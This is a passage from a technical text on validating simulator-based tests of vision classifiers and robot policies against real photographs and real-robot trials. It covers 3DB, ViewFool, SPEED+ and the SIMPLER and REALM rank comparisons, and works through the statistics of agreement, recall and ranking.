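Public datasets are unlikely to show a particular glossy mug lying on its side on a particular table. A tester who has the mug can rebuild the rendered scene with real objects and photograph it from the virtual camera's position. This physical re-creation provides P₁ for the object and pose on which the model failed. Each photograph has a matching render, so the tester can compare the model's results on each pair. Because the work is slow, samples are usually small.

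### Choosing the scenes and taking the photographs

The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the sweep and note what share of the renders the model got wrong. Then draw some renders at random from the failures and, separately, some from the passes.
2. Obtain the object that the 3D model copies. If it isn't for sale, scan a similar object and repeat the sweep with the new 3D model, or fabricate the object.
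3. Match the lens, the camera's position and the lighting to the render, then adjust the object until it lines up.
4. Give the photographer a shuffled list of scenes without the model's answers, and decide in advance how many photographs to take of each.
5. Crop and resize the photographs in the same way as the renders, run the same model and apply the same rule for a correct answer.
6. Photograph each object in the baseline condition during the same session.

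Simulated passes need to be photographed as well as simulated failures, so that the model's failure rates on the two sets can be compared. Suppose the model fails on 80% of the photographs in both sets, perhaps because the room is dark. The simulated results then don't predict which photographs it will fail on. Photographing simulated passes is also the only way to find real failures that rendering masked.

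The photographer should not know the expected result because matching a scene involves many small choices, such as whether the mug is close enough to the right angle and whether to retake a slightly blurred picture. Someone who expects the model to fail may settle for a worse photograph. The baseline photographs show whether the model recognizes the real object at all.

A sample with equal numbers of passes and failures does not have the same mixture as the sweep, so the tester has to reweight it to estimate P₁. If a is the share of simulated passes that the model also gets right in photographs, and b is the share of simulated failures that it gets right in photographs, then

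P₁ = R₁·a + (1 − R₁)·b.

For example, if R₁ is 90%, a is 95% and b is 60%, then P₁ is 91.5%. The unweighted accuracy across the photographs would be 77.5%. With this estimate of P₁ and the baseline photographs, the tester has all four accuracies needed for the difference-in-differences.

Rebuilding some scenes and photographing them again also helps, because a slightly misplaced object can change the model's answer. In the 2018 pose search, a small rotation was often enough to cause an error. If the model is right on one photograph and wrong on the other in 10% of scenes, random placement errors alone would make its correctness differ between photograph and render about 5% of the time, even if the render were perfect.

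### The studio room in 3DB

*3DB* physically re-created a simulated scene to check that the failures it had found were not artifacts of the simulation. The researchers built a 3D model of a studio room from reference pictures and reproduced its lighting with a high-resolution panoramic image. Some of the objects came from YCB, a set of household items with public 3D models, and the researchers bought others online and scanned them.

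They then rendered each object in realistic poses and places around the virtual room and ran ResNet-18 on the images. For each object, they chose five renders that the network had classified correctly and five it had misclassified. To re-create a render, they first put the object in roughly the right place. An iPhone app then laid a translucent copy of the render, or only its edges, over the live camera view, so they could line up the object and the room before taking the picture with the handheld phone.

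The network was right on both images or wrong on both in 85% of cases. According to the *3DB* team's blog post, the experiment covered eight objects, which makes 80 photographs, and about 68 of them agreed. The 95% Wilson interval for the agreement rate is 76% to 91%.

Half of the renders were passes, so chance agreement between the photographs and renders would be 50%, however accurate the network was on the photographs. For example, if the network failed on every photograph, its results would match the 40 simulated failures but not the 40 passes. Agreement of 85% corresponds to a kappa of 0.70, on the scale used earlier to compare people and networks.

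The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats ten photographs of the same object as independent. A correlation of 0.1 between results for the same object would widen the margin from about 8 points to 11, and a correlation of 0.3 would widen it to 15. Even with a margin of 15 points, the agreement would be well above chance.

Agreement tended to be worse for metallic objects, such as the hammer and the drill, than for the bowl, the mug and the sandal. The scanning method may explain this. Photogrammetry, which builds a 3D model from many photographs, doesn't measure how reflective a surface is and tends to record reflections as part of the object's colour. A bright streak on the scanned drill therefore stays in place as the drill turns, instead of moving as it would on the real one. The team adjusted the materials by hand to reduce these errors and suggested that more careful adjustment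 might raise the agreement. But ten photographs per object are too few to compare objects. If nine of ten photographs agreed for one object and seven of ten for another, a difference at least that large would arise by chance more than half the time.

Results on renders and photographs agreed well for the bowl and the mug, although both scored badly in *3DB*'s baseline table. If poor rendering had caused those low scores, the model should have correctly classified photographs of the real objects in many of the cases where it failed on the renders. The agreement supports the suggestion that the white background, or something about these particular objects, caused much of the baseline gap.

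The experiment varied only the object's pose and position, in a room modelled with unusual care. It therefore doesn't show that results on *3DB*'s downloaded backgrounds are equally reliable, and it didn't test the findings about liquids and animal skins. For the mug, *3DB* also compared some simulated patterns with existing photographs. On renders, ResNet-18 did worse when the inside or the side opposite the handle was visible. On ImageNet's validation photographs, it also struggled with mugs whose handle was hidden and with mugs seen from high camera angles. This check is rough because there are so few validation photographs per class, but it takes far less work than rebuilding a room.

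The coffee experiment would be easy to repeat with a real mug. The tester could fix a camera on a tripod, photograph the mug with coffee, milk and water in turn, and then move to the next viewpoint. The photographs would not have to match the renders closely, because the tester would compare the liquids within each viewpoint. If the probability of "coffee mug" also fell in the photographs without coffee, the way milk was rendered could not be the reason.

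### What the agreement rate can't tell

Someone planning to use a simulator wants to know how many real failures it will miss, and an agreement rate of 85% doesn't answer that. The 85% combines the share of simulated failures that also fail in photographs with the share of simulated passes that also pass. *3DB* calls these the negative and positive predictive values. Suppose that both are 85% and that 10% of simulated scenes fail. For 1,000 scenes, the results would be:

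| | Fails in photograph | Passes in photograph | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Passes in simulation | 135 | 765 | 900 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

In reality, 22% of the scenes would fail, more than twice as many as in the simulation. The precision of the simulated failures is 85%, because 85 of the 100 are real. The recall is only 39%, because the simulation had shown 85 of the 220 real failures. (Both measures return in a later section on robots and vehicles.)

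The recall is low because there are nine times as many passes as failures, so a 15% error rate among the passes produces more missed failures than the simulation finds. In general, if π is the share of scenes that fail in simulation, v the share of those that also fail in photographs, and w the share of simulated passes that also pass in photographs,

recall = vπ / [vπ + (1 − w)(1 − π)].

If v and w are both 85%, recall is 85% when half of the simulated scenes fail, but about 10% when only 2% fail. So a simulator can look equally trustworthy for a weak model and a strong one in a balanced experiment, yet miss most of the strong model's failures.

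The overall agreement also doesn't determine v and w. If all 40 simulated passes in the studio room had passed in photographs, 28 of the 40 simulated failures must have recurred, and with a simulated failure rate of 10% the simulation would have shown every real failure. The agreement would be the same if all 40 failures had recurred and 12 of the passes had failed, but the simulation would then have shown only 27% of real failures. A tester should therefore report v and w separately, as *3DB* does for each object, along with the share of all renders that failed.

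Even with separate rates, 40 passes are too few to estimate recall well. If 34 of the 40 also pass in photographs, the 95% interval for the share that fail is 7% to 29%. If v is exactly 85% and π is 10%, recall could then be anywhere from about 25% to 57%. To show that recall is at least 85% under the same assumptions, the tester would have to show that at most 1.7% of simulated passes fail in reality, which would take about 180 photographs of passes with no failures. If failures are rare in simulation, most of the photographs should therefore be of simulated passes.

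The agreement rate also tells us little about why the model failed, because it doesn't distinguish a shortcut from fragility or lost information. *3DB* doesn't report separate baseline photographs, so we can't calculate how much the poses lowered accuracy on the real objects. It also doesn't describe how the ten renders per object were chosen. If clear failures and clear passes were preferred, agreement would be higher than for a random sample, because the network is more likely to switch between right and wrong on a borderline image when the scene is photographed.

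### ViewFool

A re-creation can also begin with the real object. ViewFool (Dong et al., 2022) learns a NeRF from photographs of an object taken from many directions, then searches it for viewpoints at which a classifier fails. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) points out that earlier searches needed the object's complete 3D structure. ViewFool removes the need to find or build a mesh, and its reconstruction has the real object's colours and wear.

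The search looks for a whole region of bad viewpoints. Let v be the camera's viewpoint, described by three angles and three shifts, R(v) the NeRF's render from there, f the classifier, y the correct label, and ℓ the classifier's loss, which is large when it gives the correct label a low probability. ViewFool chooses a distribution p of viewpoints to maximize

E[ℓ(f(R(v)), y)] + λH(p).

The first term is the average loss over viewpoints drawn from p. The second is the entropy H of p, weighted by λ, which is larger when the viewpoints are more spread out. Each round draws viewpoints, renders them, measures the loss and shifts p towards the viewpoints with the highest loss.

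The spread matters because nobody can hold a camera at exactly the computed position. In tests on 100 virtual objects, ResNet-50 misclassified 98% of the objects from the single worst viewpoint found and 89% of views drawn from the distributions, so a photo taken slightly off the worst viewpoint would usually still produce a failure. When another test left out the shifts and limited the three angles to 45, 7.5 and 17.5 degrees either side of the ordinary view, the search still found a failing viewpoint for 79% of the objects. The method can't discover a diverse set of bad viewpoints, according to *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, so finding one bad region for a chair doesn't mean the other regions are safe.

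Real photographs are especially important after a search like this. A NeRF is least accurate where it had few training photographs, and the search selects any image that confuses the classifier, including a badly reconstructed one. The driving scenes that Lindström and colleagues rendered from two metres to the side show how hard it can be to separate the effect of an unfamiliar view from the effect of a worse image.

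In one set of real-world tests, Dong and colleagues used a chair, a computer keyboard, a street sign and a traffic light. The classifier recognized each object in a photograph from an ordinary viewpoint, but it misclassified all 16 photographs shown from near the computed viewpoints, four per object. The ordinary photographs are a small baseline, and they make it unlikely that the classifier has a general problem with these objects.

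The wrong labels matched less well, with only 4 of the 16 photographs repeating the error made on the render. The classifier called the rendered chair a board and gave the same label for all four photographs. It called the rendered keyboard a matchstick but labeled it a mouse in all four photographs. For the street sign and the traffic light, the render and the four photographs each had a different wrong label. The renders predicted that the classifier would fail, but were a poor guide to which wrong label it would give. Fragility to rare views would also produce scattered labels.

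These examples show that such failures can occur on real objects, but not how often. There were no photographs from viewpoints the search classified as safe, so recall is unknown. Each object took about 11 hours on one graphics processor, more than half of it spent training the NeRF.

The same team applied ViewFool to ten public videos of everyday objects and found a failing render for each one. They couldn't check these renders with photographs because they didn't have the objects. A tester who plans to photograph the results needs objects that will still be available after the search.

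### Making the object

A tester who can't buy an object that matches the 3D model can print one. In the best-known example, Athalye and colleagues (2018) used a renderer to design a surface pattern that would make a classifier label a turtle a rifle, then 3D-printed the turtle. The classifier made the same mistake on photographs taken from many angles, so an effect optimized entirely on renders can survive printing, a real camera and real light. But the researchers designed the pattern to survive these changes, so their result is weak evidence that an ordinary failure from a sweep will survive them too.

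Printing also changes the object. A printed hammer is usually plastic and a single colour, and a model may fail to recognize it for that reason alone. In *Fake or Real, Can Robots Tell?*, Tavella, Drinkwater and Cangelosi (2025) tested eight vision-language models on ten real tools and ten 3D-printed objects. A robot arm photographed the objects from above, a separate network cut each one out of the picture, and the models wrote a short description of each. The researchers scored the descriptions with CIDEr, which rewards words and phrases shared with a human description. "Metal tweezers" matched the human description exactly and scored 5.00. "Orange and black multimeter" scored 4.35 because the human description included "digital".

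Qwen 2.5 VL, which scored highest on the real tools, averaged 1.43 on them and 0.60 on the printed objects. The other seven models also scored lower on the printed objects. Serious errors included one model describing a black wing nut as a chocolate with a light brown filling and another describing a black bolt as a firearm.

But the printed objects were not copies of the real ones. The two sets share only three types of object: an adjustable wrench, a hammer and a screwdriver. Six of the other seven printed objects are nuts and bolts, while the real set has pliers, tweezers and a multimeter. A nut seen from directly above may be harder to describe than a pair of pliers, whatever it is made of. The drop therefore combines the effects of material and content, much like the gap between renders and photographs in *3DB*'s baseline table.

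Ten objects per set also leave a lot of uncertainty. Qwen's scores had standard deviations of 1.83 and 0.71, so the 95% interval for its drop of 0.83 runs from about −0.5 to 2.2. The evidence is stronger for BLIP-2, an older model whose average fell by 0.81, from 0.94 to 0.13, with a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 1.4 for the drop. All eight models described the same objects, so an unlucky choice of objects would affect all of them. The result also depends on the measure, since four of the eight models scored higher on the printed objects under ROUGE, another measure of shared words.

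A tester who has the real object can measure the effect of printing by making a true copy and photographing both in the baseline condition. Without the real object, it's better to change the render to match the print. The tester can give the 3D model a plain green plastic surface, repeat the sweep, and photograph the green print in the same poses. Because the renders and photographs then show the same object, the tester can fairly compare how accuracy changes between poses. The conclusion applies to a green plastic hammer, though, and carries over to a steel one only if the material doesn't change the effect of pose. If the vision model can't recognize even the upright print, its accuracy can't fall measurably in other poses, and the tester needs a more realistic copy.

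### A spacecraft under two lamps

Labelled photographs of a particular spacecraft in orbit hardly exist, so developers of systems that steer one spacecraft towards another train on renders and have to test on photographs of a mock-up. SPEED+, the main public dataset for this task, has about 60,000 renders of a satellite called Tango and about 9,500 photographs of a physical model of it. The model is in diffuse light, like sunlight reflected from the Earth, in 6,740 of the photographs, and under a lamp with a narrow parallel beam, like direct sunlight, in the other 2,791.

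Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, used these images to test whether a network reports low confidence when its answers are unreliable. The renders come from a rasterizer with a fast approximate shading formula, which doesn't reproduce the bright reflections and hard shadows that foil and metal produce in direct light. The renders also leave out camera sensor saturation. The renders and photographs have the same distribution of distances to the satellite, so Dolgov attributes the difference in difficulty between them to appearance.

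The network, a ResNet-50, learned from 28,000 renders to estimate the satellite's position and orientation. Dolgov then attached a margin of error to its estimates using split conformal prediction:

1. Run the trained network on 1,000 new renders and measure the angle between each estimated orientation and the true one.
2. Sort the 1,000 errors and take the 901st smallest, which was about 30 degrees here.
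3. For any new image, report the estimate with that angle as a margin. The true orientation should lie within the margin about 90% of the time, provided that the new images are like the 1,000 renders.

The table shows the average error and how often the true orientation fell within the margin. For the last two columns, Dolgov randomly changed the brightness and contrast of the training renders and added random glare, blur and noise. The ranges cover three training runs.

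| Test images | Error, plain training | Within margin | Error, altered images | Within margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New renders | 18° | 89–90% | 18° | 91% |
| Mock-up, diffuse light | 67° | 21–27% | 57° | 33–38% |
| Mock-up, direct lamp | 88° | 9–13% | 84° | 13–15% |

Random guessing would give an average error of about 126 degrees. Under the direct lamp, the margin included the true orientation about 10% of the time, when it should have done so 90% of the time. To reach 90%, Dolgov would have had to widen the margin to about 160 degrees, which covers 78% of all possible orientations.

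The same warning applies to a confidence interval calculated from renders. An interval of ±3 points, even one based on resampling whole objects, describes how much the result would vary with more objects from the same renderer. It doesn't account for the difference between renders and photographs.

The results under the two lamps also show that a better match to one kind of photograph may not help with another. Altering the training images reduced the error in diffuse light in all three training runs, but under the direct lamp the change was no larger than the variation between runs. Dolgov's explanation is that the alterations imitate smooth changes in brightness, which resemble the diffuse light more than hard shadows and glints. However, the pattern reversed when he trained only the network's final layers, so the lighting alone doesn't explain the difference.

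Recalculating the batch normalization statistics, the label-free adaptation described earlier, helped only partly. Dolgov recalculated them on half of the photographs and tested the model on the other half. The average error fell by about 5 degrees in diffuse light and 9 degrees under the lamp. The margin still held for only 24% to 40% of the photographs in diffuse light and 11% to 20% under the lamp.

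Distance, for example, interacted strongly with image type. Dolgov also calculated a 90% margin for the satellite's position, as a fixed number of metres. On renders, it held for 93% of the nearest fifth of images and 81% of the farthest fifth. On photographs under the direct lamp, it held for 58% of the nearest fifth and 0.1% of the farthest. In these photographs, the network strongly tended to place distant satellites much too close. A tester who had looked only at renders would have considered distance a minor problem.

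Confusing the satellite with its mirror image or with a view from the opposite side did not cause most of the orientation errors. Such confusions should produce many errors close to 180 degrees, but only 3% to 5% of the errors in diffuse light and 7% to 10% under the lamp were within about 17 degrees of that. Random guessing would put 19% in that range.

These results come from a fairly simple network that was trained on renders, the reverse of the usual sweep, and used low-resolution images. More capable methods have a much smaller gap between renders and photographs on the same data. A gap also appeared in an earlier competition with the same satellite, where the team with the best score on renders came third on photographs of the mock-up, with an error score 40 times as high.

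The photographs could also be used to test how a network trained on photographs performs on renders, which is the direction that matters for sweeps. A tester could train a network on some of the diffuse-light photographs, then run it on the rest, on the photographs under the direct lamp, and on new renders of both lighting setups. The results would show how lighting affects the network's performance on photographs and on renders of the same object. They would not show the effect of differences between the mock-up in a laboratory and the satellite in orbit, which can't be measured from photographs of the mock-up.

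### Photographing a screen

If the factor is the camera itself, the tester can photograph a picture on a screen instead of a real object. For ImageNet-ES, a 2024 dataset, researchers displayed ImageNet pictures on a screen and photographed them under set lighting and camera settings. The pictures' content stays the same, so any change in a model's answers comes from the new photograph. A tester who has darkened renders in software to imitate a short exposure can use this method to check whether a real short exposure has a similar effect.

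The screen adds its own artifacts, such as a visible pixel grid, reflections and a limited range of brightness. The baseline should therefore be a new photograph taken with normal settings, not the original file. Suppose a model recognizes 80% of the original files, 72% of the new photographs at normal exposure and 50% at a short exposure. The short exposure accounts for 22 points of the drop, and photographing the screen accounts for the other 8. Like the Mixed-Same backgrounds, the normal-exposure photographs are a control with the same artifacts as the condition being tested.

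The method can also help explain a rendering gap. The tester displays matching renders and photographs on the same screen and photographs them all with the same camera, so that every image passes through one more lens and sensor. If the renders were difficult because they lacked lens blur and sensor noise, the gap should shrink. If it stays the same, the cause is more likely to be the scene or its lighting. However, the original photographs have then passed through two cameras and the renders through one, and the extra step may make both sets harder to recognize. The tester should therefore check that accuracy on the photographs has not fallen much.

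A picture on a screen can't show how an object would look in different light. If the tester turns on a lamp in the room, the screen reflects it and the image looks washed out, but the shadow under a mug in the picture doesn't move. The picture also can't show the far side of the mug. The tester still has to photograph a real object to test the effects of pose, materials or lighting.

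## Whether rankings of factors and models carry over to reality

A photograph of a rebuilt scene can confirm a single failure. But many testers run a sweep to answer a broader question, such as which of two models performs better in dim light. A simulator's results can be wrong for many individual scenes and still produce the right ranking, as long as the errors don't favour one model or factor.

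### Four conclusions from a sweep

A sweep can support conclusions about the direction of a factor's effect, the order of factors by harm, the order of models, and the size of the effect. This table gives invented drops in accuracy, in percentage points, for two classifiers on the same mugs:

| Change | A, renders | A, photographs | B, renders | B, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On its side | 30 | 12 | 24 | 10 |
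| Dim light | 16 | 7 | 12 | 5 |
| Glossy glaze | 10 | 2 | 20 | 3 |

Every change lowers accuracy on both rendered and real images, but most drops are about 2.4 times too large in the renders, and the drops for gloss are 5 to 7 times too large. The renders rank the models correctly for all three changes. They rank the factors correctly for model A but not for model B, because the rendered reflections make gloss look more harmful than dim light.

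If rendering multiplied every performance drop by the same number, the rankings of factors and models would both be right and only the size of the drops would be wrong. But if rendering affects one factor or model differently from the others, it can change the corresponding ranking, so it remains uncertain whether ConvNeXt's lead over Swin on renders carries over to real images. The MPI3D experiments gave mild support for choosing a model on renders, but they tested networks that reconstruct images.

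The ranking of factors also depends on how much the tester changes each one. A slight tilt of the mug may do less harm than near darkness, but turning it upside down may do more. So simulated and real rankings are comparable only if each factor is changed by about the same amount in both.

Models can be ranked by their accuracy after a factor changes or by how much accuracy they lose. A model that is better at everything will tend to rank higher on accuracy in both simulation and reality, even if the simulator misrepresents the factor. Comparing the drops in accuracy is a stricter test of what the simulator shows about that factor.

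### Comparing two rankings

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures how closely two orders of the same models agree. If dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks, and there are n models without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)].

Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and random orders average 0. The formula ignores how far apart the models are. Suppose four policies, which are networks that control a robot, have these invented success rates at picking up a mug:

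| Policy | Reality | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 65% |
| B | 78% | 63% | 40% |
| C | 50% | 35% | 45% |
| D | 30% | 20% | 25% |

Each simulator swaps one neighbouring pair, so ρ is 0.8 for both. But Simulator 1 swaps A and B, which are almost equally good in reality, while Simulator 2 ranks C above B, even though B's real success rate is 28 points higher.

To take this into account, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, proposed the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV. For each policy, the tester finds the others that the simulator wrongly puts above or below it and notes the largest real difference in success rate. The MMRV is the average of these differences:

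MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · 1[simulation reverses the order of i and j],

where Rᵢ is policy i's real success rate. For Simulator 1, the largest differences are 0.02, 0.02, 0 and 0, so the MMRV is 0.01. For Simulator 2 it is 0.14. Lower is better.

Li and colleagues also report Pearson's correlation, r, which measures how closely the simulated and real scores follow a straight line. They point out that a simulator can rank every policy correctly and still get a lower r because the scores follow a curve, and that noise can change r a lot when the policies are about equally good. The MMRV, by contrast, can't exceed the range of real success rates, so if all the policies are within 3 percentage points of one another, even a useless simulator scores 0.03 or less.

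### Five robot policies in three simulators

The broadest comparison of simulators by these measures is *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026). It tested five vision-language-action policies (π0, π0-FAST, π0.5, GR00T N1.6 and GR00T N1.7) on nine tabletop tasks, such as picking up objects and opening drawers. It made four kinds of change to the tasks, altering the image (blur, contrast and lighting), the layout of the objects, the wording of the instruction, or the object to be handled.

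The policies ran in VLA-Arena, which uses the MuJoCo physics engine; SIMPLER, which Li and colleagues built; and REALM, which has more realistic images and which Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues introduced in *REALM* (2025). They ran for 11,800 trials in simulation and 1,115 on a real robot. The table shows the rank correlation between each simulator's order of the policies and their order on the real robot.

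| Change | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Layout | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Wording | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| New object | 0.50 | not tested | 0.70 |
| Mean ρ | 0.575 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Mean MMRV | 0.060 | 0.128 | 0.030 |

No simulator was best for every kind of change. VLA-Arena's ranking of the models matched the real one exactly when the wording changed, but was unrelated to it when the images changed. Under image changes, GR00T N1.7 came first and π0-FAST last on the real robot, but they came fourth and second in VLA-Arena. Poor rendering may be responsible, since MuJoCo's images also confused the vision tools in *VoLo*. For image changes, SIMPLER had a slightly higher rank correlation than REALM but a worse MMRV (0.102 against 0.046).

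Five policies can be ranked in only 120 ways, and a random ranking reaches a ρ of 0.7 or more 12% of the time. That chance falls below 5% only for a ρ of 0.9 or more, and just two of the eleven correlations in the table are that high.

The real ranking is also uncertain. For each kind of change, each policy had five real trials per task, or about 45 over the nine tasks. At a success rate near 50%, the 95% interval for the difference between two policies is about ±21 points, so even a perfect simulator would often fail to match the real ranking. REALM's mean MMRV corresponds to ranking mistakes of about 3 points, well within that interval, so they may come from noise in the real trials.

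The four real rankings also agree with one another, with an average pairwise ρ of 0.65. The policies' real ranking under one kind of change therefore predicts their real ranking under another almost as well as REALM did. REALM's own ranking was the same for three kinds of change and differed by one swap for the fourth. Its ρ of 0.70 may mostly reflect which policies are better in general, which is useful for choosing a policy but less useful for diagnosing a weakness.

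The team concludes that a simulator's fidelity matters more than small differences between tasks. To test this, they replaced a banana in one REALM task with corn, a zucchini, a hotdog, a carrot and a cucumber. Success rates changed, but the ranking of the policies did not. This supports the conclusion, but all five replacements are long and thin like a banana, and the test covered only one task. The simulators differ in physics and robot control as well as images, so comparing them can't show how much rendering contributes.

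### The order of factors

To compare which changes did the most harm, the team calculated a normalized sensitivity for each policy and kind of change. If S_d is the policy's success rate under change d, then

I_d = (S_max − S_d) / (S_max − S_min),

where S_max and S_min are its highest and lowest success rates among the changes tested. The least harmful change gets 0 and the most harmful gets 1. The four values together form the policy's sensitivity profile. These are the averages over the five policies:

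| | Image | Wording | Layout | New object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.008 | 0.241 | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| REALM | 0.000 | 0.473 | 0.644 | 1.000 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.095 | 0.031 | 1.000 | 0.297 |
| SIMPLER | 0.540 | 0.340 | 0.670 | not tested |

REALM ranked all four changes in the right order but overstated the relative harm from new wording. In VLA-Arena, changing the layout did the most harm to every policy, and new objects did much less. This may be because VLA-Arena's unfamiliar objects were easier to handle. The team matched the other changes across simulators but used each simulator's own set of unfamiliar objects.

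A profile doesn't show how large the effects are. Success rates of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% give the profile 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, and so do rates of 50%, 49%, 48% and 47%. The normalization also leaves out the unchanged condition, so a 0 marks the least harmful change, not necessarily a harmless one.

The formula puts a 0 and a 1 in every profile, which can make agreement look stronger than it is. Across five policies and four changes, 10 of the 20 values are fixed at 0 or 1. If a simulator identified the most and least harmful change for every policy but assigned the other ten values at random, spread evenly between 0 and 1, its expected Pearson correlation with the real values would still be about 0.75. REALM's correlation of 0.875 is better than that, but less impressive than it first looks.

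The 20 values also aren't 20 independent tests. New objects were the most harmful change for all five policies, both in REALM and on the real robot, so the agreement is close to a single result about the order of four changes. A simulator would get that order right by chance 1 time in 24.

### Light fine-tuning in the simulator

The team next fine-tuned the policies on a few demonstrations per task, recorded in REALM, and repeated the simulated tests. Their results then matched the real ones better:

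| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Order of policies, mean ρ | 0.700 | 0.875 |
| Order of policies, mean MMRV | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| Sensitivity profile, Pearson's r | 0.875 | 0.970 |
| Sensitivity profile, mean absolute error | 0.110 | 0.041 |

The error in the profile is the average distance between the simulated and real values. Before fine-tuning, nearly all of this error came from layout and wording, where REALM was off by about 0.22 on average. After fine-tuning, their average error was at most about 0.08.

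Five demonstrations per task improved several measures and ten gave the best overall match with reality, but with twenty the profile matched less well than with none. The team attributes this to the policies overfitting to the simulated tasks and becoming less sensitive to changes such as new wording. Fine-tuning also lowered some success rates, such as those of the π policies at stacking cubes, so a better match with reality doesn't require better performance.

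Without real trials, a tester would not have known to stop at ten. The team judged the amounts against the same real trials that measured the improvement, so the result needs checking on new tasks or policies. The demonstrations also varied object positions, so the policies were trained on one of the changes under test. For diagnosis, keeping the demonstrations in the baseline condition would be safer, as with the adaptation of classifiers described earlier.

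### SIMPLER's original results

SIMPLER did much better in Li and colleagues' own tests than in the 2026 comparison. They had matched its scenes to the robots they used in the real trials. They placed a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects, projected real textures onto the 3D models and adjusted the colour of the robot's arm. Their alternative method was to randomize the lighting, background and textures and average the results. The table compares the two methods for six policies on a Google robot.

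| Task | r, matched | r, randomized | MMRV, matched | MMRV, randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a can | 0.976 | 0.960 | 0.031 | 0.084 |
| Move one object near another | 0.855 | 0.887 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Open or close a drawer | 0.942 | 0.486 | 0.027 | 0.235 |
| Mean | 0.924 | 0.778 | 0.056 | 0.143 |

Randomizing the scene worked about as well as matching it for two tasks, as measured by Pearson's r, but much worse for drawers. This supports the earlier advice to keep random test settings within the range found in reality. However, the high correlations are partly due to the choice of policies. Three of the six were versions of RT-1 from the beginning of training, 15% of the way through, and the end, and almost any simulator should rank a trained policy above an untrained one.

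Making only part of the scene realistic could worsen the match between simulated and real rankings. With three policies on the drawer task, the MMRV was 0.087 without any visual matching. Matching the background and the drawer's texture to the real scene, but not the robot's arm, worsened it to 0.142. Matching the arm too improved it to 0.050. Li and colleagues suspect that inconsistencies between parts of an image can confuse a policy. With only three policies, one swapped pair could account for these differences, but the result is still a reason to test each change to a renderer rather than assume it helps.

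#### Factors that mattered on the real robot too

Li and colleagues also compared the effects of five factors on two versions of RT-1, one of which was trained on artificially altered images. In both simulation and reality, moving the camera or changing the table's texture lowered success the most, while lighting and distracting objects mattered less. For table textures, the drops were also similar in size. New plain colours lowered success by 2% in simulation and 4% in reality, and new patterns lowered it by 24% and 25%.

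They then used the simulator to predict which of two policies would be more sensitive to the real arm's appearance. In simulation, Octo-Base failed every time with the original arm but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one of the recoloured arms, while RT-1-X was less affected by the change. When the team wrapped the real arm in different gift papers, Octo-Base was again the more sensitive. This is modest evidence, because a guess between two policies would be right half the time, but the team found the weakness in simulation before anyone had tested for it on the real robot.

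A later check, *AutoEval* (2025), had less favourable results. Its team, which included two of SIMPLER's developers, ran each policy 50 times per task and found that SIMPLER matched reality well for some tasks, such as opening a drawer, but not for others. The Open-π0 policy did very badly at putting a simulated eggplant in a sink but often succeeded with a real one. The gap depended on the model, as it did for the driving detectors tested on NeRF renders, so one policy that does unusually badly in the simulator can distort an otherwise correct ranking.

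*MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a closer match between simulation and reality for picking up objects. Policies' results in simulation had a rank correlation of 0.98 with their results in 752 real trials from RoboArena, a shared programme of robot tests. For opening and closing things, there were fewer real trials and the correlations were less certain.

### Ranking fifteen changes in REALM

Sedlacek and colleagues had tested REALM themselves before the 2026 comparison, using nearly 800 pairs of simulated and real trials that covered three policies, seven tasks and five visual or physical changes. Simulated and real progress on the tasks correlated strongly, both overall and for each change. They then used the simulator alone to rank 15 changes by how much they harmed performance. An unfamiliar object was the most harmful, followed by a new object pose and distracting objects. Lighting ranked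 fourteenth, and blur and contrast ranked last.

The ranking covers three times as many changes as the real trials did. In particular, the real trials did not check any of the changes in wording. The measure behind the ranking also ignores direction:

RMSD = √[mean of (r_changed − r_default)²],

where r is a policy's average progress on a task, from 0 to 1, and the mean runs over policies and tasks. A new camera position sometimes improved the policies' results, but an improvement raises this score as much as a loss does. A tester who wants an order of harm should average the signed differences as well.

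Chance also raises the score, because squaring prevents positive and negative errors from cancelling. Each average came from 25 trials, so if progress varied between trials with a standard deviation of 0.35, chance alone would produce an RMSD of about 0.10. The four purely visual changes all scored at least 0.12, so the lowest of those scores could be mostly noise. Repeating the default condition with new random starts would measure how large an RMSD chance produces.

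Weak policies made the effects harder to measure. GR00T N1.5 made so little progress in the default condition that its performance could not drop much further, and Sedlacek and colleagues left it out when discussing individual changes. Accuracy on the mug in *3DB*'s baseline test was 13%, which also left little room for a drop.

### The Colosseum

In *THE COLOSSEUM*, Pumacay, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested 14 factors on 20 simulated tasks and repeated four of them with a real robot arm and 3D-printed objects. They used PerAct, a policy that builds a three-dimensional grid from colour and depth images. They trained one copy on simulated demonstrations and tested it in simulation, then trained another on real demonstrations and tested it on the real robot.

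Neither copy was tested on unfamiliar-looking images, so there was no rendering gap of the usual kind. The experiment shows whether a factor harms the same type of policy similarly in both worlds, which is good evidence about how difficult the factor is. It doesn't show whether a policy trained on real images would respond normally to renders.

With no factor changed, the two copies' success rates differed by 6.67 points. They differed by less than 5 points for five factors: the handled object's texture, the light's colour, the table's colour, the table's texture, and distracting objects. Each rate came from about 120 trials, so the 95% interval for a difference is roughly ±13 points, and the true differences could be larger.

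The paper's main result is an average R² of 0.614 between simulated and real success rates. R² is the share of the variation in one set of rates that a straight-line fit to the other explains. It was between 0.74 and 0.94 for seven factors, but between 0.46 and 0.52 for the handled object's colour, the table's texture and the camera's position.

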